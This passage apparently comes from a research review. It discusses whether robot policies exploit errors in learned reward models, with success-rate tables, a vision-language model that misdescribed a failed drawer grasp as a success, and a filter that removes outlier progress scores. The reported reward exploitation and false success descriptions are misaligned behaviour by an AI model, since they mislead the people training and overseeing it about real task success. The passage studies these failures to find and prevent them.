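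The drawer experiment of Luo and colleagues is still the best evidence that a policy exploits such a reward model. Training on Robometer's rewards made a robot open the wrong drawer more often. Drawers are common in robot data, so Robometer had probably been trained on similar instructions. A reward model that confuses familiar objects is unlikely to do better with unfamiliar attribute-object pairings, but the experiment did not test any.

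Lee and colleagues trained a real robot on two tasks, using rewards from either a person, RoboReward, or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (a Google robotics model). The table gives the policy's success rate over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Move the monkey onto the towel | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
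| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The Gemini model wrongly gave the top score to a robot that had missed the handle and left the drawer closed, and to one that was still holding the toy monkey above the towel. When Lee and colleagues prompted it to describe the first video, it wrote that the gripper had closed around the handle and pulled. It seems to have described what usually happens rather than what the video showed. A policy could learn to exploit errors like these, but the low success rates don't prove that one did, because missed successes also slow learning, and the same model gave only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened the drawer. To show exploitation, the predicted reward would have to rise while true success stayed flat. Neither task included a wrong object that the robot might have been rewarded for choosing, so mistakes about which object the words meant had little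 chance to appear.

ReWiND's policies received a bonus for every true success, which makes it hard to observe whether they would exploit errors in the learned reward. The bonus was 200 and the learned reward could add at most 128 over a whole episode, so succeeding always earned more than collecting mistaken rewards. On eight of the simulated tasks, these policies reached a success rate of 79%, about twice that of policies trained with the Video-Language Critic of Alakuijala and colleagues. On the real robot, where a person supplied the success signal, Zhang and colleagues found that the method did not help a policy that confidently carried out the wrong task. They attribute this partly to a penalty for departing from the policy's earlier behaviour. Policies given a new instruction may often start out confidently carrying out the wrong task.

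Another approach is to filter out false scores before a policy can use them. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (Yong, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) used vision-language models, without fine-tuning them, to estimate how far a household robot had progressed. The models sometimes reported a sudden jump because they had mistaken something else for the target. Since the robot earned a reward only for exceeding its best progress so far, one false peak could prevent it from earning any reward afterwards. The method therefore compared each estimate with its neighbours and removed outliers, such as the 0.9 in the sequence 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2. It also used these scores for only the first 200,000 of 50 million training steps, so the policy had little time to exploit any remaining errors.

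This filter catches errors that come and go between frames, but not the errors of a model that ignores colour. As the robot reaches for the red cup, grasps it and lifts it, such a model's score for "lift the blue cup" rises as smoothly as it would for the blue cup, so comparing neighbouring frames cannot reveal the mistake.
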